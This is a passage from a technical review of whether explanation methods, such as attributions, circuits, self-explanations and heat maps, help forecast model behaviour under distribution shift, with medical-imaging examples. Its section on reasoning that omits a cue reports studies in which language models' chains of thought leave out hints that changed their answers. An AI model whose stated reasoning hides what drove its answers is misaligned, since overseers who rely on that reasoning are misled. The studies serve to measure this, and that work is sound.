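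One model outputs *x* for values up to 0.2 and then slopes downwards at a rate of 5.25. Another outputs −*x* up to 0.2 and then slopes downwards at a rate of 7.25. Both output 0 for this patient and have an average output of −1, so both give an attribution of 1. Yet near the patient's value, the first model's score rises with the measurement, while the second's falls. Different slopes beyond 0.2 could produce any other attribution without changing how either model behaves near that value. The same construction works with more features, because linearity lets the proof treat the feature of interest separately.

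A doctor who sees only the attribution has to give the same answer for both models. If the doctor says "falling" with probability *h* when the attribution is 1, the doctor detects the falling model with probability *h* and clears the rising one with probability 1 − *h*. Sensitivity plus specificity therefore cannot exceed one in the worst case, and tossing a coin achieves the same total. The theorem holds for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart, provided that some reference data lie outside the range of interest and that the type of model is flexible enough to bend as the two examples do, as ordinary neural networks are.

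People draw the inferences that the theorem undermines. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. In general, a model can be sensitive to a feature whose attribution is zero.

The theorem is about the worst case among all the models a network could represent, and training might rarely produce models like the two above. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, moved features by up to 10% of their range, and recorded how the outputs changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, both on the direction of the change and on whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular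 data sets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, whereas doctors look at highlighted regions, so the results are less informative about how people use heat maps. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

The result does not apply to some questions. Attributions recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is enough to predict the effect of a small enough change.

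The most general way around this problem is to change the feature and run the model again. For models whose output cannot change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting sensitivity. This takes little computation, but someone has to construct the altered inputs, which is easy for a watermark and much harder for a scanner the developer has never seen.

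### Whether a network has only one mechanistic explanation

Studying a network's internals may not avoid these problems. The weights determine the computation completely, but a circuit is a simplified account of that computation, and several such accounts may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

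Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be worked out in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They enumerated its sub-networks, or circuits, and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with their activity, which gives about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

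The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for the neurons that implement it. They used a stricter test, in which replacing the neurons' values with values from another input had to change the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried passed, in a total of 159 different placements. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not remove the problem of multiple readings.

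Whether it matters that several explanations fit the same model depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge a pragmatic view that accepts several explanations as long as each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable for XOR, because there are only four combinations of inputs and every perfect circuit gives the right answer on all of them. An image classifier can receive vastly more inputs than any validation set contains, so two circuits could agree on every validation image but imply different answers for images from a new scanner. The validation data would then be insufficient to identify a single explanation, just as it is insufficient to identify a single model.

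It is uncertain how far results from such small networks apply to larger ones. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they could not search the rest of it. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why.

### Whether circuits stay the same when the data change

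In large models, researchers cannot list every possible circuit, but they can repeat the search on different data and compare the results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) did this for three small language models and three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its noun. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either.

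Circuits found on 100 new data sets, drawn from the original examples with repeats allowed, had an average overlap of 0.56, which for two circuits of equal size means sharing about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.79 with new examples of the same kind and 0.80 with reworded prompts. The analyst's choices could matter more than the data. On one task, changing how the method combined scores across examples and how it switched components off produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical one was only 0.09. The 2025 study says this instability does not prove that several explanations are equally valid, because some of it may come from small samples and approximations in the search. It tentatively suggests an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

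A circuit that is stable across examples may still reveal little about how a model performs a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found across six tasks and five language models that stability and task specificity depend on the size of the circuit's parts. When the parts were large (attention heads and whole blocks of neurons), a median of 88.6% of one example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. But disabling another task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as disabling the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. These circuits were stable largely because they contained parts that the model uses across tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples.

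A change in a circuit's structure doesn't necessarily mean that the model computes anything differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models, keeping the task fixed (copying a word from an earlier repetition) and varying how common the words were in the models' training text. Circuits for rare and common words differed in structure only slightly more than circuits from repeated extractions for words of the same frequency. Some connections appeared only in the circuits for one frequency band. Adding these to the connections shared by all the circuits improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.

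Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks arbitrarily among many interchangeable circuits for one mechanism. Even so, a user's forecast could depend on which circuit the search returned. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92% of the more common words right, but circuits found on more common words got only 72% of the rarer words right. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger and including most of what the common-word circuits contained.

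Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed more than word frequency and found real differences in mechanism. They wrote variants of the same task, for example with more people in the sentence or with a passive verb, and tested whether the circuit from one variant could reproduce the model's behaviour on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 variant pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

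In another experiment, Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of box questions and addition problems. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes, even though a circuit found on either task alone was nearly useless for the other. A circuit that scores well on a data set can therefore combine two mechanisms, and researchers cannot tell this from the score. The risk for deployment is greatest when one of the mechanisms is rarely needed on the validation data. The search averages its scores over all examples, so the parts that handle a few unusual inputs could fall below the cut-off.

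The two 2026 studies varied different things, so they disagree less than they seem to. Both suggest that comparing circuit structures is a poor way to tell whether an explanation still applies. In the tests by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. A better check is to run the circuit on unlabelled inputs from the new source and see whether it gives the same answers as the full model.

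### Explanations designed to hold under shift

Some researchers have tried to build the required stability into the explanation. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* illustrates why an ordinary surrogate model can fail. Suppose two features are always equal in the available data. The model checks only whether the second is positive, while the surrogate checks only whether the first is. The surrogate appears perfect because it agrees with the model on every example. If the features become independent and each is positive half the time, the two will agree only half the time.

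The method in that paper chooses the explanation *E* that stays closest to the model *B* when each input *x* undergoes the worst change δ in a permitted set Δ:

$$\hat E=\arg\min_{E}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The loss ℓ measures disagreement. In the two-feature example, changing one feature alone would expose the faulty surrogate. On data from health care, criminal justice and education, the resulting explanations held up better than LIME and SHAP across subgroups, such as patients from different counties, and were at least as accurate on the original data.

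In this method, Δ contains small changes concentrated on a few features. Such changes plausibly describe some differences between patients' records, but they poorly describe the effect of a new scanner, which may change almost every pixel at once.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for circuits. Its method starts with a set of examples of one concept, such as photographs of crocodiles. It deletes each example with a fixed probability, runs an existing circuit search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that the search includes almost every time. The main image experiments used a deletion probability of 60% and a required frequency of 95%. With these settings, the decision to include a component would, with 99.9% confidence, stay the same if someone added one photograph to the original set, or removed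 or replaced one. Larger example sets allow guarantees that cover up to 59 such edits.

The guarantee therefore covers small changes to the data used to find the circuit, but not changes to the inputs the model later receives. Anani and colleagues point to concurrent work that certifies a circuit's faithfulness under small changes to its inputs, but only for small models and simple image sets. For larger shifts, they rely on experiments in which they switched off everything outside a circuit and measured how often the remaining network recognised the circuit's class.

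| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (artificially degraded photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (objects in unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

Anani and colleagues present these figures as evidence that certified circuits generalise better, but part of the improvement may come from the scoring. They tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would have scored 100% on crocodiles. The figures also use whichever circuit size scored best on each test set, which a developer could not know without labelled images from the new source.

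Even if the circuits capture the concept of a crocodile, they do not describe how the full model classifies these photographs. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time and the full model 7% of the time, so they disagreed on at least 87% of the images. The parts of the network outside the circuits evidently determined most of the model's answers there, and a forecast of its accuracy based on the circuits alone would have been badly wrong.

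## Whether explanations help an observer predict a model's next answers

A direct way to test an explanation is to give it to an observer, either a person or another model, and count how many of the model's answers to other inputs the observer predicts correctly. A model is simulatable to the extent that an observer can do this. Correct predictions are evidence for faithfulness, completeness and stable computation together, at least on inputs like those tested. They are not evidence for tracking, because the observer predicts what the model will answer, whether or not it is right. *Self-CTRL*, a 2026 paper that uses *Self-CTRL* (2026)

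 as the name of its training method too, gives the example of a language model that explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but if the explanation is true, anyone can work out which harmless requests the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

### Measuring what an explanation adds

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, describe two kinds of test. In forward simulation, the observer studies examples of the model's behaviour and then predicts its outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees one input with the model's output and predicts the output for an altered version of that input. In both, the effect of explanations is measured by subtracting the observer's accuracy without them from the accuracy with them, because an observer can often guess a model's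 answer from the input alone.

Suppose an observer predicts 70 of a model's 100 answers without explanations and 82 with them. The gain is 12 percentage points, out of a possible 30. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call the ratio of the two the normalized simulatability gain:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}=\frac{0.82-0.70}{1-0.70}=40\%$$

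If the explanation concerns the same input whose output the observer has to predict, it may simply give the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, control for this by checking whether the observer can name the model's answer from the explanation alone, without the input. They calculate the gain separately for explanations that leak the answer and those that do not, then average the two figures with equal weight. Suppose that 80 of the 100 explanations leak:

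| Explanations | Number | Correct without | Correct with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak the answer | 80 | 56 | 76 | +25 points |
| Do not leak it | 20 | 14 | 6 | −40 points |
| All | 100 | 70 | 82 | +12 points |

The adjusted score is (25 − 40)/2 = −7.5 points. The explanations appeared to help, but the ones that did not give away the answer made the observer's predictions less accurate.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues found a similar result with a model they trained to judge how two sentences are logically related and to explain its judgements. Given the explanations, the observer (another language model) predicted 93.7% of the model's outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points. That score gives equal weight to explanations that leak the answer and those that don't, so a few cases can have a lot of influence. About 97% of the explanations that people wrote for the same task leaked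 the answer, so the other 3% determined half of their score.

Testing the observer on inputs other than the explained one avoids much of this problem and is closer to forecasting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also gives the observer explanations of the test inputs, but these list only important parts of the input, to avoid leakage. Such a test can compare explanation methods, but it is less relevant to forecasts, because a developer has to run the model on a new input to compute an attribution for it, and that run already reveals the answer.

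### What people gain from attributions

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of classifiers that rated film reviews as positive or negative and classifiers that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations came from LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then saw explanations of the original 16 examples and predicted the same outputs again. The model got half the inputs wrong, so students could not succeed by working out the right answers.

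Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted 62.7% of the outputs on reviews and 70.7% on census records. LIME raised their accuracy on census records by 11.3 points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Prototype explanations, which compare an input with similar known cases, raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). No other effect was clearly different from zero. This is weak evidence that the methods help, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons by grouping the same 2,166 responses by type of data and again by type of test. Chance alone would make about one of those comparisons statistically significant. The prototype explanations also came from a model designed to produce them, so that result does not show that explaining an existing model helps.

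One of the failures involved a review that began "A bittersweet film". Anchor, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to produce the model's output, identified the word "bittersweet" as sufficient for a positive rating. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", two other words changed, and the model's rating became negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave students no basis for predicting the new rating. In Woodward's terms, the altered review was outside the explanation's domain of invariance. Across all the methods, only seven of 13 predictions for this review were correct.

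Studies of heat maps have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw the maps correctly predicted an image classifier's outputs 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people who did not (p = 0.045). The maps accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between participants. But *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an earlier study in which visual attributions did not help people predict the answers of a model that answers questions about pictures.

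*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, covering many tasks besides prediction. The maps had no effect more often than they helped, and they sometimes made performance worse. They also led people to assume the model was right even when it was wrong. This is a particular problem for forecasting, because an observer who assumes the model is right will not foresee its errors.

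People's opinions of an explanation are also a poor guide to its usefulness. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated explanations from 1 to 7, but their ratings were not a reliable sign of whether they would predict the model's output correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Language models' explanations of their own answers

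Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write about their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader of that explanation would expect GPT-4 to say the same about pork belly, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

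Chen and colleagues had language models write ten follow-up questions for each explanation. Human annotators decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied, and the researchers compared this with the model's actual answer. On yes-or-no questions, the two matched about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. These figures exclude the roughly two-fifths of follow-up questions for which the explanations implied no answer. The researchers did not test how well people could predict the answers without an explanation, so the figures do not measure how much the explanations helped.

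How convincing people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how accurately it predicted the model's other answers. There was also no clear difference between explanations written after the answer and chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering.

### Reasoning that omits a cue

Other researchers check whether a model's reasoning mentions something known to have changed its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. For cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, they used another model to judge whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length before answering, described the professor's influence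 in 59% of these cases. A model built on the same base but without this training did so in 7%. When the cue was a user's objection followed by "Are you sure?", all the models rarely or never described its influence.

The tasks are artificial, and some of the explanations may have omitted the cue because it didn't affect the answer. Models changed their answers on about 1% to 5% of questions even without a cue, compared with typically 10% to 30% with one. Still, most of the omissions would mislead a forecaster. Anyone who relied on reasoning that didn't mention the professor's opinion would expect the same answer when that opinion was removed, but the researchers had chosen questions on which the answer was different.

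Models vary widely in how often their reasoning omits a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that their reasoning acknowledged such hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These rates also depend on how researchers define an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

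A hospital that sees only a model's final answer may have much less to go on than a developer who can also read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the final answer did not. In 11.8%, neither did. However, the search relied on keywords, so it could count a reference to the hint even if the model didn't acknowledge that the hint had affected its answer.

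### Whether self-explanations improve prediction

An explanation that omits one influence on a model's answer can still help an observer predict the effect of others. Mayne and colleagues tested this with 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of questions, most of them based on records about people, such as medical patients and employees. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation.

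Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11% to 36.5%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. This is the best evidence here that self-explanations have predictive value, because the study tested many models and included the baseline that Chen and colleagues lacked.

The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence that the explanations describe how each model reached its answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. These substitutes provided about 88% to 95% of the original normalized gain. They attribute the remainder to models' privileged knowledge of themselves, but most of the benefit may come from information that any capable model could supply, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.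 A forecaster can use that information whatever its source, but it gives little assurance about a model that reasons unusually.

The benefit also depended on the predictor. The three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5, because the stronger ones predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Part of the gain came from correcting a bias. Without explanations, all five predictors too often expected the model to change its answer when it did not.

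Some explanations failed seriously, which the averages don't show. Normalized gain averaged 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6% on moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. For one of Google's Gemma models, explanations made predictions on these dilemmas substantially worse, with a normalized gain of −30.4%. Mayne and colleagues warn that average gains may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

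People may gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers abandoned a correct prediction because the explanation included a persuasive detail that had no effect on the model's next answer.

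Language models that did the same task gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on their strength. They first judged whether they could infer an answer, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but those annotators were judging what an explanation logically implied. Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted the model's answers, which is closer to what hospital staff would do. Gains measured with language models as observers may therefore overstate how much explanations help hospital staff.

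### How far the test inputs lay from the explained ones

Most of these experiments tested predictions on inputs closely related to the ones explained.

| Study | Inputs on which observers predicted the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal, forward test | Other reviews or census records from the same data set |
| Hase and Bansal, counterfactual test | The explained input with some words or values changed |
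| Chen and colleagues | Follow-up questions written to suit the explanation |
| Hong and Roth | Follow-up questions, including small edits to the original question |
| Mayne and colleagues | In most cases, records from the same data set that differed in at most two features |

Some of Hase and Bansal's altered reviews were out-of-distribution in the sense that no real reviewer would have written anything so odd. But odd wording is a poor substitute for the changes that occur in deployment, such as a new scanner or a different mix of patients.

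Mayne and colleagues chose close variants because predictions about distant inputs also depend on what else the model knows. In their study, at least seven of the nine features in a heart disease profile stayed the same. When they raised the number of features allowed to differ from one to three to five, the normalized gain for the model they tested fell steadily. All the records came from the same data set, so the decline occurred without any change of hospital or population.

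In *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations*, Verma, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tested whether if-then rules that predict a classifier's outputs still work when the data shift. The rules take the place of the observer. Like the faulty surrogate described earlier, a rule can fit the original data perfectly while relying on a feature that only coincides with the one the model uses. In their experiments, rules learned from the original data predicted the model less well when those data were altered. Adding artificial out-of-distribution examples during learning reduced the problem, but the developer has to anticipate the change, as with other explanations designed to hold under shift.

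## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts before they fail

Explanations are most likely to be useful when they expose a shortcut, because claims that a model will fail are the easiest to support. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection to it, such as the hospital tag that classifier B used.

Medical models have often learned shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers, and cancer detectors that picked up staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory. Neural networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn, and a printed marker is easier to learn than the appearance of an infected lung. The validation data usually contain the same markers, so a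 good score doesn't reveal the shortcut. Some researchers call this reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large US project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each patient. A less accurate system learned if-then rules that people could read. One surprising rule, recounted in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

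In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of this pattern would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The project team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. The team could have corrected this, for example by retraining without the asthma feature, but could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

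Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the data sets with a more accurate kind of readable model:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *y* records whether the patient died, and *g* converts the probability of death into log odds. Each *f* is a curve or a two-way chart that a doctor can look at, and the model adds their values. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. On the held-out patients, the model's AUC was 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which combine many decision trees. Its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk of death.

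The graph showed only that the model lowered its estimate for asthmatic patients. It took medical knowledge to see that this was suspicious and knowledge of how hospitals admitted patients to explain it. Testing on held-out data could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those data had also received intensive care. Deleting the asthma term would probably have lowered the test score.

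Whether the asthma rule is a mistake also depends on how people use the model. In slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana says the original model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under existing care, and the rule helps with that.

Another of the 2015 graphs points to a failure unrelated to treatment. Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff entered zero when the rate was normal or had not been measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered every patient's actual heart rate, the model would therefore receive values it had never encountered for most patients. Someone who looked at the graph could foresee this problem, but a test on held-out patients with the same coding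 would miss it.

These are good examples of foresight, but they come from a model that serves as its own explanation, so the explanation was guaranteed to be faithful and complete. A post hoc explanation of the neural networks might have been unfaithful or incomplete. The predicted harm to asthmatic patients was also never confirmed, because the project never used the networks on patients.

### COVID-19 classifiers

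DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, applied post hoc explanations to neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use*, they first built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies. Because the same training recipe can produce many different models, they then made small adjustments to it and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they worked, reports that the models ignored clinically significant signs and relied on features specific to each data set, such as text markers and patient positioning.

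The researchers discovered the failure when the models performed worse on new data sets, and only then used explanations to identify the shortcuts. The explanations pointed to particular parts of the images, but recognising that a text marker is not a sign of infection required medical knowledge.

The explanations were still useful for forecasting. A drop in performance could also come from a different mix of patients or different equipment, and by itself it does not indicate what will happen at a third hospital. Once developers know that a model relies on text markers, they can expect problems wherever the markers differ. But the researchers already had a reason to look for a shortcut, which a developer lacks when the only data available are validation data on which the model scores well.

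### Models with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not know what to look for. They trained networks to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. They planted a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. For example, they pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty group.

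To check that a network *f* had learned to rely on a planted signal *c*, they took images without the signal that the network had not assigned to the associated class *j*. They then added the signal and counted how often the network changed its answer to *j*:

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+c)=j\ \big|\ f(x)\neq j\big)$$

They called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. Because they knew in advance whether each network relied on the signals, they could check whether the explanations were right.

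They tested four ways of making heat maps: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network). They compared maps using an index of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. Their three measures correspond to different situations:

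- The known-signal measure compares a spurious network's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value means that someone who checks such an image will see the problem.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the maps that a spurious and a normal network produce for images without the signal. A high value means that someone who has only such images will notice nothing.
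- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' maps for images with the signal. A high value means that a normal network will look as if it relies on the signal. A variant compares the normal network's map with the ideal one.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

| Measure | Signal | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
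| Known signal | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map | Tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they largely missed the blur, even though the networks trained on blurred images met the same threshold for reliance.

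A highlighted tag was also weak evidence that a network relied on it, because the maps of normal networks highlighted it too. On the dog photographs, normal networks' plain-gradient maps were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). The printed tag's sharp edges may be the reason. *RoentMod* (2025), which describes a system for editing chest X-rays to find shortcuts, cites studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers randomised the model's weights, which suggests that the maps reflect patterns in the image, such as edges. Sensitivity to edges may also explain why guided backpropagation scored highest both for finding the tag and for false alarms.

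Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a signal unknown to the user, but their cause-for-concern figures are hard to interpret. For three of the four methods, maps from the spurious and normal networks were only weakly similar, so there was some difference to notice. But maps may also differ between networks trained with different random seeds, and the measure does not separate that variation from the effect of the shortcut. The measure also applies only if the user sees no images with the signal. Ordinary validation data would include some, and a developer who looked through enough maps would come across them.

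The other types of explanation had similar limits. TCAV, which tests a network's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied those as concepts, but it missed the blur. It gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the researchers supplied only clinical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not statistically distinguish the spurious networks from the normal ones. They also examined a method that cuts images into segments and proposes the segments as concepts, so that the user might not need to think of the tag. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

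Rankings of training examples could confirm a suspected shortcut, because a network that relied on the tag ranked more tagged images near the top when the image being explained was tagged. But the rankings could falsely reassure a developer who suspected nothing. One sign of a healthy ranking is that most of the top examples belong to the same class as the image being explained, and that proportion rose when a network relied on the shortcut.

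### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

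| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Model outputs only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only if they had received a warning and saw TCAV scores. The explanations had some effect even without a warning, since unwarned participants who saw them gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw only its outputs. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and participants who saw ranked training examples also gave the normal model a 3.

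A radiologist might do better than these participants, since they would recognize that a hospital tag is not part of the anatomy and would probably object to a map that highlighted it. But they would first have to find such a map, and *RoentMod* points out that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to identify shortcuts. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds that a shortcut often appears in a different position in each image, which makes it harder to spot, and that summaries of a whole data set frequently miss shortcuts the model uses only occasionally.

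Expertise does not help people spot a shortcut that relies on a signal they cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital and the make of scanner among the known shortcuts in medical imaging. It also cites work in which models could predict patients' race from several types of scan, although experts could see no sign of it.

### Information that people cannot see

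Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) that explanations contain more information about unknown shortcuts than people extract from them. They object that the similarity measures used by Adebayo and colleagues are hard to interpret. Artificial heat maps that they made from pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map.

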